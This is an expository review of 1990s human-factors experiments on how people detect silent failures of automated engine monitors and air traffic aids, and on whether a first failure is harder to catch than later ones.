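# The single-failure monitoring experiments of the 1990s and the first-failure effect

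## Silent failures, single failures and first failures

In a 1996 study, the psychologists Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman had volunteers fly a simple simulated aircraft while supervising a reliable automatic engine monitor that failed once per half-hour session. The volunteers caught the failure in 58% of sessions. In a short practice block without the automation, the detection rate for engine malfunctions had been 83%.

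The experiment belongs to a series that Parasuraman, Molloy and their colleagues ran in the 1990s, and it is still used in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Later authors have drawn two different lessons from it. One is that people monitor dependable automation poorly. The other is that the first failure of such automation is harder to catch than later ones, which is called the "first-failure effect". Whether the experiments support this second claim depends a good deal on what counts as a first failure, and authors do not all use the term the same way.

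### Failures that give no alarm

A person who supervises automation is responsible for a job that a machine does. For example, the machine may read a gauge and act when the reading is out of range. The person checks the same gauge often enough to notice when the machine fails to act, and then does the job by hand. *Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) calls the person's work error management and divides it into detecting, understanding and correcting the error. The experiments of the 1990s studied detection.

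In a silent failure, automation fails to do its job and gives no alarm, so only a person who checks the raw display can notice. For example, a greenhouse might have an automatic opener that lifts the roof vents when the air passes 30 degrees, while a gardener potting seedlings underneath has agreed to keep an eye on the thermometer. One hot afternoon the opener's motor jams. If the opener has a fault buzzer, the gardener hears it and cranks the vents open. Without a buzzer, the failure is silent, and the gardener has to notice it from the thermometer, which is the raw display here. The closed vents are no clue in themselves, since they should be closed on a cool day. The gardener has to check the thermometer at the right time, even though every earlier check that afternoon showed there was nothing to do.

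A miss occurs when the person does not respond to the failure within the time allowed. For the gardener that might be the ten minutes before the seedlings wilt; Molloy and Parasuraman allowed 10 seconds. A miss therefore covers the person who never looked and also the person who looked, hesitated and reached for the crank too late. (Engineers who work on alarms often use "miss" for the machine's own omission, the alarm that should have sounded and did not. Here the word always refers to the human.)

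Reliability is the percentage of problems that the automation handles. If the greenhouse overheats twenty times in a summer and the opener lifts the vents on nineteen of those occasions, its reliability is 95%. In the engine experiments, reliability is the percentage of engine malfunctions that the automation detects and corrects. *Learning From the Slips of Others* (de Visser, Beatty and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes reliability, which is how well an algorithm actually performs, from credibility, which is how well people believe it will perform. A gardener who has read glowing reviews may expect an opener with 95% reliability to work every time.

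Manual control means the opener is unplugged and the gardener watches the thermometer and works the vents alone. In the experiments, participants under manual control found and corrected the engine malfunctions themselves. This provides a baseline for how often people catch the same kind of malfunction without automation. The 83% above is a manual-control figure.

Some failures are only partly silent. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which a red light alerted participants to every system fault. An automated aid then named the cause. Nothing signalled when the aid named the wrong one, and participants could find out only by opening the underlying readings. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, makes a similar distinction between incorrect advice,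 which people may follow instead of checking, and missing advice, which leaves a problem unnoticed by people who have stopped looking. The engine monitor's failures were of the second kind. Evidence from wrong advice is only indirectly relevant to them, since a person who has just received a diagnosis at least knows when to check.

*Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) discusses the limits of the concept of failure when the boundaries of the system are widened. Suppose the vent opener works perfectly but somebody hung its sensor in the shade. One can blame the opener, the installer, or the gardener who never moved the sensor, depending on where the system ends. The engine experiments mostly avoid this problem because their system boundary is narrow. In them, a failure means that a gauge goes out of range and the automation does not correct it as it is supposed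 to.

### Single, first and rare

A single failure is the only automation failure in a session, which is one continuous stretch of work. A first failure is the first automation failure a person meets, whether or not others follow. If the gardener has never seen the vents jam before and they jam once on Monday afternoon, the failure is both single and first. If they instead jam three times that afternoon, the first jam is still a first failure, but none of the three is a single failure. If they jam once that afternoon but the gardener has dealt with jammed vents for ten summers, the failure is single but not first.

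Neither "single failure" nor "first failure" implies a low failure rate. One failure in a session gives a reliability of 75% if the session holds four problems and 99% if it holds a hundred. Any machine that fails at all can have a first failure, and an unreliable one will tend to have it sooner. How many failures a person has experienced also depends on chance. If the 95% opener fails at random, about 36 gardeners in 100 will not yet have had their first failure after twenty hot afternoons (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), although their openers are no more reliable than their neighbours'.

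For very dependable machines this gap becomes very large. Slides from a July 2021 National Academies event describe a "black swan" failure, which has a frequency of 0.1% in the population and "never" for the typical individual user. An engineer looking at the whole fleet sees a small known rate, but the user has only seen the machine work, so any failure that user encounters will almost certainly be the first. People who care about rare failures are therefore interested in first failures, although a laboratory has to produce the first failure on schedule and can seldom reproduce the years of good service before it.

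There is also some reason to doubt that the rate alone determines how people fare. Wickens and Xu (2002), in *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*, reviewed the experiments on imperfect automation and found only a relatively weak link between how reliable the automation is and how badly people fare when it fails. They separated the effects of the initial failure from those of later ones, a distinction that depends on whether the person has already experienced a failure.

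A first failure can come late, though "first" is also easily confused with "early". Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after repeated exposure to automation that worked correctly, so their first failure comes late by design. Reichenbach and colleagues gave some participants the aid's first wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and others after twenty.

The difference between a single failure and a first failure matters when a person works two sessions and meets one failure in each. Both are single failures, but only the one in the opening session is a first failure. An experimenter who pools the two sessions gets a sound detection rate for single failures but not for first failures, since half of the events are second failures. The 58% in the headline result is a share of sessions, so it cannot by itself show whether the first failure was harder to detect. Separating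 the sessions only partly helps, because by the second session the person has also had more practice and may be more bored. A cleaner comparison gives one group an earlier failure and another group none, then presents both with the same failure at the same point.

Because the failure is silent, the gardener who misses Monday's jam may never learn of it if the evening cools the greenhouse before any seedling wilts. When the vents jam again on Thursday, the experimenter records her second failure, but as far as she knows, the opener has never failed before. The definition used here counts a failure as "met" when it happens on the person's watch, whether or not she notices it. This keeps the counting simple, but it also means that someone can meet a second failure with the same expectations as a beginner, which would tend to shrink any difference between first and later failures. In any experiment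 that compares the two, it therefore helps to know what participants learned about the failures they missed.

The other case is a person who practised on eight faults before the automation was switched on. If the automation later fails, that is still a first failure, because the eight faults were in the engine and the automation was not yet in use. Reichenbach and colleagues count in the same way. They trained their participants to identify and manage seven possible faults without the aid, and still treated the aid's first wrong diagnosis as the first automation failure. The participants had been warned that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, but they had not yet experienced it failing.

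After eight faults in manual practice, a person knows what an out-of-range gauge looks like and which control corrects it, so if she later misses a fault, ignorance of the signal is unlikely to be the reason. But the practice may also have taught her to expect faults often. She saw eight in a few minutes, whereas under automation only one fault goes uncorrected in half an hour, and people tend to detect frequent signals more readily than rare ones. The drop in detection from manual practice to supervision can therefore reflect the presence of the automation, the rarity of the event, or both, and neither is the same as an effect of the failure being the first.

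### Two meanings of the first-failure effect

The term "first-failure effect" can refer to a claim about detection, that people catch a first failure less often or more slowly than later ones, or to a claim about trust, that a first failure lowers a person's trust in the automation more sharply than later failures do. Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding reliance on automation*, credit Wickens and Xu with the argument that the first failure reduces trust and reliance more than subsequent ones, and they cite the 1996 experiment as evidence for the effect. De Visser and colleagues also use the term in the trust sense, for a first failure that anchors a person's later dealings with the system. However, the main result of the 1996 experiment is a detection rate, which does not measure how far people's trust fell after a failure.

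The two claims concern different moments. Poor detection comes from what the person was doing up to the failure, such as how often she looked at the gauge. Loss of trust comes after the failure, and only if she finds out about it. A gardener who misses a silent jam and never hears of it has no reason to trust the opener any less. For her trust to fall too, she would have to learn of the jam later, from wilted seedlings or an experimenter.

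The claims could still be linked over time. Reichenbach and colleagues proposed two feedback loops. In the first, correct advice raises trust, so people check less, and if nothing bad follows, they check even less. In the second, a failure lowers trust and makes people more careful. If that account is right, a sharp fall in trust after the first failure would help explain why people catch the next one.

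Their results fit both meanings, with reservations. Of the 44 participants who had never experienced a failure of the aid, nine (20.4%) followed its wrong diagnosis at the end of the run, compared with two (4.5%) of the 44 who had experienced one at the start. This roughly fits the detection meaning, though the counts are small and the error was wrong advice under a red light, not silence. Trust ratings dropped steeply after a first failure and less after a second. The second drop may have been smaller partly because trust was already lower before it. In the group that had experienced an early failure, trust recovered slowly and never reached the other group's level.

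Research on trust has not settled the effect of timing either. *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving study from December 2025, describes earlier findings as inconclusive because one experiment found that late failures damaged trust more than early ones and another found the reverse. It suggests that differences in method may explain the contradiction. Comparing early with late failures is again different from comparing first with second failures.

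Either claim can be true without the other. Someone might miss first and fifth failures equally often, yet lose the most trust after discovering the first. From here on, unless otherwise noted, "first-failure effect" means poorer or slower detection of a first failure rather than a sharper loss of trust, because Molloy and Parasuraman measured detection.

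## The engine-monitoring experiments of 1993 and 1996

Molloy and Parasuraman based their 1996 experiment on one that Parasuraman, Molloy and Indramani Singh had published in 1993. Both experiments used the same simulator and engine gauges, but the automation failed many times in each session in the 1993 experiment and once in the 1996 experiment.

### The task battery

The simulator was the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program that J. R. Comstock and R. J. Arnegard described in a 1990 report from NASA's Langley Research Center. It imitates the mix of tasks in a cockpit but requires no knowledge of aircraft, so researchers can recruit students instead of pilots. The battery is still in use. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) used a modified version, and *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) used an open-source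 version with 72 undergraduates at Macquarie University.

The full battery has four tasks: tracking, fuel management, system monitoring and communications. Parasuraman's group left out communications. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Naval Air Warfare Center, describes the other three, which participants performed at the same time in separate windows on a 14-inch colour monitor.

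In the tracking task, a circular target drifts around its window and the participant uses a joystick to hold it in the centre. The stick controls the target's speed rather than its position, so the participant has to ease off before the target reaches the centre or it will overshoot. The program produces the drift by adding several sine waves, the fastest of which takes about 16 seconds per cycle. The target therefore drifts slowly but continuously, and a participant who looks away for long will find it off centre.

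Fuel management is more of a planning task. The participant has to keep each of the aircraft's two main tanks at a specified level by pumping fuel in from several supply tanks. The pumps run at different rates, and now and then one cuts out for 60 seconds, so the participant has to find another route for the fuel. If the flows are roughly in balance, the participant can leave the tanks alone for a while, but has to come back before the levels stray too far.

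In the engine task, called system monitoring, four gauges with moving pointers represent temperatures and pressures. Normally each pointer fluctuates within one mark of the centre of its scale. In a malfunction, the point around which it fluctuates shifts up or down. Since the pointers are always moving, the participant has to notice that one is moving around the wrong point.

Either the participant or the computer can do each of these tasks. In the monitoring experiments, participants always did the tracking and fuel management themselves, while the computer handled the gauges.

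### One malfunction, second by second

Suppose the pointer on one of the pressure gauges shifts upwards. If the automation works, a red warning light comes on above the gauges and the computer brings the pointer back to the centre within 4 seconds. The response keys for the monitoring task do nothing during this time, so the participant can only watch the automation correct the malfunction.

If the automation fails, the red light does not come on, and a green "OK" light, which is lit whenever the automation has detected no malfunction, stays on. The pointer keeps fluctuating around the wrong point, and the participant has 10 seconds from the start of the malfunction to press that gauge's function key. After a correct press, the pointer returns straight to the centre and holds still for 1.5 seconds to confirm the response. If the participant does nothing, the program resets the gauge at the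 end of the 10 seconds.

The green light makes this kind of failure slightly worse than a silent one. It is on whenever the automation has detected no malfunction, regardless of what the gauges show, so a participant who checks the light instead of the gauges will conclude that everything is fine even when the automation has missed a malfunction. The red light comes on every time the automation succeeds, so participants regularly see evidence that it works.

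When a participant misses a failure, the pointer returns to the centre and the session carries on, so someone who was watching the tracking window for those 10 seconds has no way of finding out that anything happened. In the 1992 procedure, confirmation followed correct responses only. In the version used in *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, however, a green border appeared around the gauge after a correction within 10 seconds and a red border after a late or missed one, so a participant who missed one failure would know about it before the next.

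The gauges were also isolated from the rest of the simulated aircraft. An uncorrected malfunction went away after 10 seconds, and nothing in the 1992 description suggests that it affected the tracking or the fuel. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* changed this to make the battery more realistic. In that version, the gauges showed the power supply to the fuel pumps, and an out-of-range gauge made a pump fail temporarily. Participants in the 1990s experiments were told to catch engine malfunctions, but missing one had no consequences in the simulation, which may have made the gauges easier to neglect than a real engine.

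The 10-second limit also determines how often a participant has to look. Someone who glances at all four gauges every eight or nine seconds will catch practically every failure, while someone who glances at them every 30 seconds, and reads them instantly, will catch about one in three. A participant with a low detection rate may therefore still be checking, but at intervals too long for a fault that lasts 10 seconds.

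### Constant and variable reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) investigated what leads people to monitor automation badly. They based their hypothesis on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a mindset that forms when a person first encounters a device and strengthens when the device behaves the same way in later encounters. Langer thought that routine, repetition and very high or very low workload encourage it, and all of these occur in a cockpit.

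The researchers reasoned from this that consistency might matter more than quality. If automation always performed at the same level, even a mediocre one, people would settle on an opinion of it and stop checking, which variable performance would prevent. They also expected the two groups to perform similarly at first and diverge over time.

Workload was also part of the reasoning. According to Prinzel's *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002), Parasuraman and his colleagues thought an earlier study by Thackray and Touchstone had failed to produce complacency because its sessions were short and its participants had only one task. They therefore ran one experiment with all three tasks and another with the gauges alone.

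The two experiments had 40 participants. The 1992 report evidently describes the three-task experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43, which would leave 16 for the experiment with the gauges alone. *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, a companion paper by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), also reports 24 participants, all non-pilots, with the same tasks and the same main result. The two papers may well describe the same people, so their agreement should not count as a replication.

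Each participant completed four 30-minute sessions, each made up of three continuous 10-minute blocks. Each block contained sixteen malfunctions at unpredictable intervals, four on each gauge. Half were upward shifts and half were downward. The experimenters varied how many of the sixteen the automation corrected. For each participant in the constant condition, this number was the same in every block. For those in the variable condition, it alternated between a low and a high level from one block to the next, with half of these participants starting low and half starting high.

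| Condition | Malfunctions corrected by the automation, per block | Failures left to the participant, per block | Failures over the first ten blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 | 20 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 | 70 |
| Variable | 9 and 14 in turn | 7 and 2 in turn | 45 |

The totals cover only ten blocks because the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the fourth session to simulate a complete breakdown. During these two blocks, participants had to deal with all sixteen malfunctions themselves.

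A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives the reliability levels as 88% and 52%. The 88% is 87.5% rounded, but the 52% seems to be a mistake. With sixteen malfunctions in a block, the automation can correct eight (50%) or nine (56.25%), but not 52%. Prinzel also gives 56.25% and 87.5% for the 1993 study.

Before the experiment, participants trained on all three tasks and practised them by hand for 10 minutes. The experimenters asked them to give the tasks equal attention and told them at the end how well they had done. They then told participants that the computer would take over the monitoring, so they should concentrate on the tracking and the fuel. They added that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it and respond to any malfunction it missed.

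Participants knew from the instructions that failures would occur and that catching them was part of the job, so their misses cannot be attributed to a belief that the machine was perfect. But the experimenters had also asked them to look mainly at the other windows, so the low detection rates may partly reflect obedience to the instructions. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because all participants received the same instructions.

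### What the 1993 experiments found

When participants had all three tasks to do, those in the variable condition detected 82% of the automation's failures and those in the constant condition detected 33%, according to the averages in the 2010 review. The difference was not statistically significant in the first 10-minute block but was significant in each of the next eleven. Detection stayed low in the constant condition but was above 80% in the variable condition after the fourth block. The researchers had predicted roughly this pattern, although the variable group already had some advantage early on.

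Several simpler explanations for the gap do not fit the data well. Both groups had detected malfunctions at similar, high rates under manual control, so the variable group was probably not better at the task to begin with. Reaction times did not differ between conditions, so the variable group does not seem to have made fewer errors by taking more time over its responses. It also did no worse at tracking or fuel management, which suggests that it did not watch the gauges at the expense of its other work. If so, participants in the constant condition could have checked the gauges more often without much loss elsewhere.

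The design largely rules out another explanation of the gap between conditions, that people detect more failures when there are more to detect. If half of the constant condition had two failures per block and half had seven, the average was 4.5, the same as in the variable condition. Parasuraman and colleagues argued instead in 1992 that the failure rate did not seem to matter, because the high-reliability and low-reliability halves of the constant condition did not differ significantly. This argument is weaker, because an even split of 24 people would put only six in each half, and a real difference between such small groups could easily go undetected. Participants in the high-reliability half also had only two failures per block, so each could score only 0, 50 or 100% on a block.

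Another possible explanation is loss of skill, since people may get worse at a task when a computer does it for them. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults worked in 10-minute blocks, first with every task under manual control, then with one task automated, then by hand again. They went through this cycle four times. The researchers found no lasting drop in performance after the return to manual control, but warned that longer periods of automation might still do harm.

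The same experiment suggests that the workload from other tasks impairs monitoring somewhat, at least while a person is still learning to combine them. When the computer took over the tracking or fuel task, participants responded faster to the engine gauges. They also detected somewhat more malfunctions, although this gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p < .06). The advantage shrank as participants got more practice.

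In the experiment with the gauges alone, participants had no tracking or fuel management to do, and they detected nearly all of the failures whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The gauges were evidently easy enough to read for someone who was looking at them, so the low detection rates in the three-task experiment cannot be due to a display that hid the malfunctions. The lack of a difference between constant and variable reliability is harder to interpret. Because both groups detected nearly all of the failures, neither could do much better than the other, and constant reliability might still have affected how participants watched the gauges without affecting their scores.

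Poor monitoring also lowered the combined performance of human and machine. Over the blocks with automation, the computer corrected on average about 72% of malfunctions in each condition. If participants caught 82% of the remaining 28%, they and the computer together corrected about 95% of malfunctions; if participants caught 33%, the total was about 81%. These estimates are rough because they apply one average rate to every block, but they agree in direction with the 1992 report, which found better combined performance in the variable condition.

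The gap was larger still after the shutdown. With the automation off, participants in the constant condition improved but did not reach the level of those in the variable condition. This is a little surprising, because they had by then completed ten blocks and now had a malfunction to deal with every 37 or 38 seconds on average. The researchers had not tested any reliability above 87.5%, but they concluded that complacency could limit performance after a total breakdown even where the automation had been between 99% and 100% reliable.

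In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen and found the same difference between constant and variable reliability.

### Many failures in one session

The 1993 study cannot show whether a first failure is harder to detect than a later one. In their first half-hour, participants had six failures in the high-reliability condition and twenty-one in the low-reliability condition. A detection rate of 33% over ten blocks therefore almost entirely reflects later failures.

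The pattern over time fits poorly with a simple version of the first-failure effect, in which people become more careful after experiencing a failure and detection improves as failures accumulate. Detection did improve in the variable condition, but in the constant condition it stayed low across blocks, although every block contained at least two failures. The first and later failures did little to make participants in the constant condition more careful.

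One way to reconcile the two is that participants knew only about the failures they caught, since a missed failure left no trace. At a detection rate of 33%, someone in the high-reliability half would have noticed about seven failures in 100 minutes, or one every 15 minutes, which may have been too few to change anyone's habits. This explanation works less well for the low-reliability half, where someone detecting failures at the same rate would have noticed about 23.

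### Why a 12% failure rate seemed unrealistic

The more common objection to the 1993 study was that its automation was too unreliable for most people to keep using. Even in the high-reliability condition, it missed one malfunction in eight, an average of one failure every five minutes. An airline would take such engine monitors out of service, and a pilot who had to fly with one would probably turn it off and watch the gauges. The participants could not turn it off, because the experimenters had decided that the task would be automated.

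The objection matters because researchers wanted to apply the findings to real cockpits, and more realistic automation could change the result in either direction. People have more reason to trust a machine that almost never fails, so they might check it less and miss more failures. This was the view in the 1992 report for reliabilities above 99%. But the misses in 1993 might have depended on participants supervising a plainly defective machine while the experimenters encouraged them to concentrate on something else. The comparison between 56.25% and 87.5% reliability found no significant difference, but it does not settle the matter because both levels are far below anything an engineer would accept in an aircraft.

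A much lower failure rate also creates a second problem, unrelated to trust. Psychologists had known for decades that people watching for rare signals tend to miss more of them as the watch goes on, with or without a machine's help. This is called the vigilance decrement. If automation fails only once in half an hour, people may miss the failure for the same reason they would miss a rare blip on a radar screen. A realistic test therefore had to distinguish how much of the difficulty came from the automation and how much from the rarity of the failure and the long wait.

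### The design of the 1996 study

Molloy and Parasuraman answered the objection by letting the automation fail only once in each 30-minute session. They divided 36 student volunteers into three groups.

Like the participants in the three-task experiment of 1993, the multitask group tracked the target and managed the fuel by hand while supervising the automatic engine monitor. The monitoring-only group supervised the same engine monitor with no other task, as in the second experiment of 1993. The simple-task group watched a stream of squares, with no engine or automation, and had to respond when one square was smaller than the others. This happened once in a session.

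The multitask and monitoring-only groups have the same gauges and failures, so comparing them shows the effect of the additional tasks. The simple-task group provides a link to older research on vigilance, in which people typically watch a plain display for a rare change. A comparison between this group and the multitask group is less controlled, because squares differ from gauges in appearance and difficulty, and a person watching squares has no machine to rely on.

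Before the sessions, participants practised on one block with eight signals and a later block with a single signal. The later block showed them how scarce signals could become, so the long wait in the experimental sessions was not a complete surprise, although half an hour is much longer than a short practice block.

Everyone then worked through two 30-minute sessions, each with one failure (or one small square, for the simple-task group). The failure came early in one session, within the first 10 minutes, and late in the other, within the last 10. Half of the participants had the early failure in their first session, and the other half had it in their second. With this counterbalancing, any general effect of practice should affect early and late failures alike. If everyone had had the early failure first, a difference between early and late failures could have come from the extra practice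 that people have by their second session.

The same arrangement helps in comparing first and second failures, although Molloy and Parasuraman did not design the study around that comparison. Each session had as many early failures as late ones, so the timing of the failure within the half-hour cannot explain a difference between the sessions. The extra half-hour of work could still explain it, because no group had its first failure in the second session.

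The experimenters gave no feedback between the two sessions, so a participant who missed the first failure had probably seen only successes when the second session began.

Molloy and Parasuraman gave their participants the same supervisory job as in 1993, presumably with a similar warning that the automation was not completely reliable, since it would make little sense to ask people to supervise a machine without saying that it might need correcting. Participants would have known from such a warning that the automation could fail, but not how often. In 1993, failures were frequent enough for participants to find this out within a few minutes. In 1996, they would have had to rely on the warning and their memory of the practice blocks until the automation failed.

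How reliable the automation seemed would also depend on how many malfunctions it corrected before it failed. At the 1993 rate of sixteen every 10 minutes, a session would contain 48 malfunctions, and the automation would be about 98% reliable if it failed once. An early failure would then follow at most 15 successful corrections, and a late one between 32 and 47. These numbers are illustrative, not the actual 1996 counts. If a session had only ten malfunctions, one failure would lower reliability to 90%, hardly better than in 1993.

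The 1996 design gave less precise estimates because each participant had only two chances to detect a failure, compared with dozens in 1993. With twelve people in a group, one person's response changes the group's detection rate for a session by about 8 percentage points. Comparing early and late failures within the first session alone, where every failure is a first failure, would leave six people on each side. Molloy and Parasuraman could not add more failures to improve the estimates, because after a second failure in a session the automation would no longer have been the kind they wanted to study.

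## First failures compared with later ones

To test for a first-failure effect in detection, an experimenter has to give the same people at least two automation failures and see whether they detect the first less often, or more slowly, than a later one. The failures also have to be comparable. If the later one stays on the screen longer, or comes when people have less other work to do, they may detect it better for that reason rather than because they have already experienced a failure. With only one failure, an experimenter can establish that people detect it badly, but not that they would detect a later one any better.

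Testing the same people twice rules out the possibility that one group was more attentive than another. By the later failure, however, these people have had more practice and are probably more tired. A second group can help by working through the same events for the same length of time without automation. This group has no automation failures to learn from, so any change in its performance must come from practice, fatigue or the events themselves.

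### Two failures in a two-hour watch

An air traffic control study that predates the engine experiments has most of these features. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested forty students for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was planning computer aids to warn controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The planners did not expect the aids to detect every conflict, so the researchers wanted to know whether people would notice the ones the aids missed.

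The students sat at a console that looked like a radar unit. The screen showed two flight paths that did not cross, with eight aircraft on each. A label beside each aircraft gave its identity, altitude and speed. The students had to watch for two kinds of event, each lasting up to 90 seconds. In the first, which was easy to see, three Xs replaced the altitude in a label. In the second, two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which students could detect only by comparing labels. After finding such a pair, they judged whether the two aircraft were in conflict.

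Half of the students had a computer aid that displayed an alert whenever it detected two aircraft at the same altitude. The other half had to find every pair themselves. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs that appeared over two hours, a reliability of about 92%. It missed one about midway through the first half-hour and the other in the last 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers had told the aided group that the aid would probably miss a few pairs and that backing it up was an important part of the job, but did not say how often events would occur.

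Both failures were silent, since no alert appeared, and the unaided group saw the same pairs of aircraft at the same times.

| Group | Response time, first failure | Detected | Response time, later failure | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aided | 28.2 s | 20 of 20 | 26.0 s | 15 of 20 |
| Unaided, same events | 14.1 s | 20 of 20 | 23.9 s | 16 of 20 |

(Thackray and Touchstone reported totals of 35 and 36 detections out of 40, and that every miss occurred in the last half-hour. The separate counts follow from this.)

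At the first failure, the aided group took twice as long to respond as the unaided group, a statistically significant difference. At the later failure, the difference shrank to about 2 seconds and was no longer significant. This looks like a first-failure effect, and it is the best evidence for one among the early experiments.

However, the aided participants were hardly any slower at the first failure than at the later one. Their average time fell by only 2.2 seconds, which is small compared with the spread in individual times (standard deviations of about 19 and 16 seconds). The gap between the groups closed mainly because the unaided group became almost 10 seconds slower.

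The aided group might have slowed down about as much as the other group if it had not learned from the first failure. If so, fatigue alone would have raised its average to about 38 seconds, and greater care after the first failure brought it down to 26. All twenty aided participants detected the first failure, so they all knew from experience that the aid could miss a pair. Both groups also reported similar increases in tiredness over the two hours.

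But the two groups had done different work. Comparing altitudes is probably the most tiring part of the task, and the aid did most of it for its users. The unaided group took an average of 19.8 seconds to find a pair in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second, whereas aided participants took about 6.6 seconds after an alert, with no sign of slowing. The aided group may therefore have been less affected by fatigue and have learned nothing from the first failure. A third group whose aid failed only at the end would have helped to separate these explanations, but there was none.

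The slow response to the first failure may also have had little to do with trust in the aid. By then, the unaided group had already found several pairs by comparing altitudes. The aided group had done this in practice, but during the session the aid had pointed out every pair so far. They may have been slow because they had not yet settled into the search. The aid had also given them at most five alerts before it first failed, too few to test whether a long run of successes makes a first failure hard to catch.

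The detection counts do not support a first-failure effect. Everyone in the aided group detected the first failure, but a quarter of them missed the later one. The unaided group showed almost the same pattern, so fatigue is a more likely reason for the later misses than the aid.

The average response times for the later failure seem to leave out the people who never responded. Five misses counted at the full 90 seconds would contribute 22.5 seconds to an average over twenty people, so for that average to be 26.0 seconds, the other fifteen would have had to respond in an average of less than 5 seconds. That is faster than participants found a pair when the aid had just shown them where to look. Counting each miss as 90 seconds raises the averages to about 42 seconds with the aid and 37 without it. By this measure, the aided group was much slower at the later failure than at the first.

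Thackray and Touchstone did not claim a first-failure effect. They had predicted that people would come to depend on the aid, so the aided group would do worse than the unaided group, especially at the end of the session. Since the only significant difference came at the beginning, they rejected the hypothesis and concluded that they had no evidence that the aid reduced alertness or efficiency at detecting conflicts. They suggested that the instructions to act as a backup had motivated the students to stay alert. They also warned against applying the result to future systems with extremely low failure rates, and thought a proper answer might require lengthy field studies.

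Their conclusion seems reasonable for detection rates but a little generous for response times, since taking twice as long to notice a conflict could matter to an air traffic controller. They noted that neither group missed any Xs or became slower to detect them, which means people were still scanning the screen. But a person can notice three Xs without comparing any altitudes, so this is weak evidence that the aided group was still searching for pairs.

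Parasuraman and his colleagues raised two objections to this study, one about its single task and one about short sessions. The first is plausible, but the second is less convincing because the watch lasted two hours, as long as the four sessions of the 1993 experiment combined.

### Order in the 1996 experiment

Molloy and Parasuraman designed their experiment for another purpose, but it allows a more direct comparison because each participant had a comparable failure in each of two sessions. They found no order effects, and so no evidence that participants detected the failure less often in the first session than in the second.

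The multitask group's 58% detection rate does not show a first-failure effect in detection, because it covers second failures as well as first ones. The comparison between the two did not favour the effect either.

A defender of the effect can reply that participants had no feedback, so those who missed the failure in the first session had no more reason to expect one in the second. If a failure makes people more careful only when they notice it, the second failure was in effect another first one for many participants.

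The reply is somewhat convincing. With twelve people in the multitask group, 58% corresponds to 14 detections in 24 sessions, or about seven per session if they were evenly split. Only seven people would then have noticed a failure before the second session. Suppose that noticing it raised their chance of detecting the next failure to 90%, while the other five stayed at 58%. Detection in the whole group would rise to about 77%, or nine people out of twelve. The seven would have benefited substantially, but chance could easily produce an increase from seven detections to nine.

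The small sample makes the result uncertain even without this complication. If the 14 detections had been split into five in the first session and nine in the second, detection would have risen from 42% to 75%, but the difference would still not have been significant on an exact test. Significance would have required a split of about four and ten. The absence of order effects therefore rules out a very large first-failure effect in the multitask group, but not a moderate one.

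Practice and boredom could also have hidden a real difference between the sessions, because they affect performance in opposite ways. Comparing the people who caught the first failure with those who missed it would not help much. Those who caught it were probably better or more diligent monitors from the start, so they would probably do better in the second session whether or not they had learned anything.

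Still, these points explain only why the experiment might have failed to detect an effect, and do not make the experiment evidence that the effect exists. The argument from feedback also replaces the claim with a new one, that people detect failures poorly until they have *noticed* one. This may well be true, but testing it requires an experiment in which participants find out about the failures they miss.

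Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, used a simulator with feedback of this kind. Participants drove a farm vehicle with an automatic system that warned them of deer ahead. They could also check for deer themselves by holding down the space bar to see the view outside. If the system missed a deer and the participant did not respond within 15 seconds, the screen showed the word "COLLISION" and the participant lost an acre of harvest. A participant who missed one silent failure therefore learned of it before the next. The simulator also recorded when people held down the space bar, which is a more direct measure of checking than a detection rate. An experimenter could use a similar arrangement in the engine task to test whether people look at the gauges more often after learning of a first failure.

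### Detection when failures recur

If people become better at catching failures after the first one, they should do well when failures keep coming. The 1993 experiment gives little sign of this. In its constant condition, participants detected 33% of the automation's failures over a long series, and almost all of the failures in that series came after the first. The detection rate for the single failures of 1996 was higher, at 58%, which is the opposite of what a first-failure effect would produce.

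The comparison between 33% and 58% is only suggestive, because the figures come from different experiments with different people. The 1993 participants worked for longer under automation. The 1996 participants had practised on a block with only one signal, which may have prepared them for a long wait. The 58% figure represents 14 detections in 24 sessions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 76%. That range is, if anything, too narrow, because each person contributed two sessions.

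The comparison also calls for caution because it depends on which 1993 group is used. Participants in the variable condition of 1993 also had many failures, and they detected 82% of them. Compared with that group, the single failures of 1996 look hard to catch, as expected if there is a first-failure effect. The constant condition is arguably the better match, because the automation in 1996 also behaved the same way from one session to the next. But the match is not exact, because automation that fails once in half an hour works perfectly for long stretches, unlike the constant automation of 1993.

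Detection rates over the course of the 1993 experiment also gave little sign that experience of failure helped, and this evidence does not depend on comparing different studies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that the constant group did substantially worse than the variable group after about 20 minutes, when the automation had already failed at least four times for everyone in the constant group.

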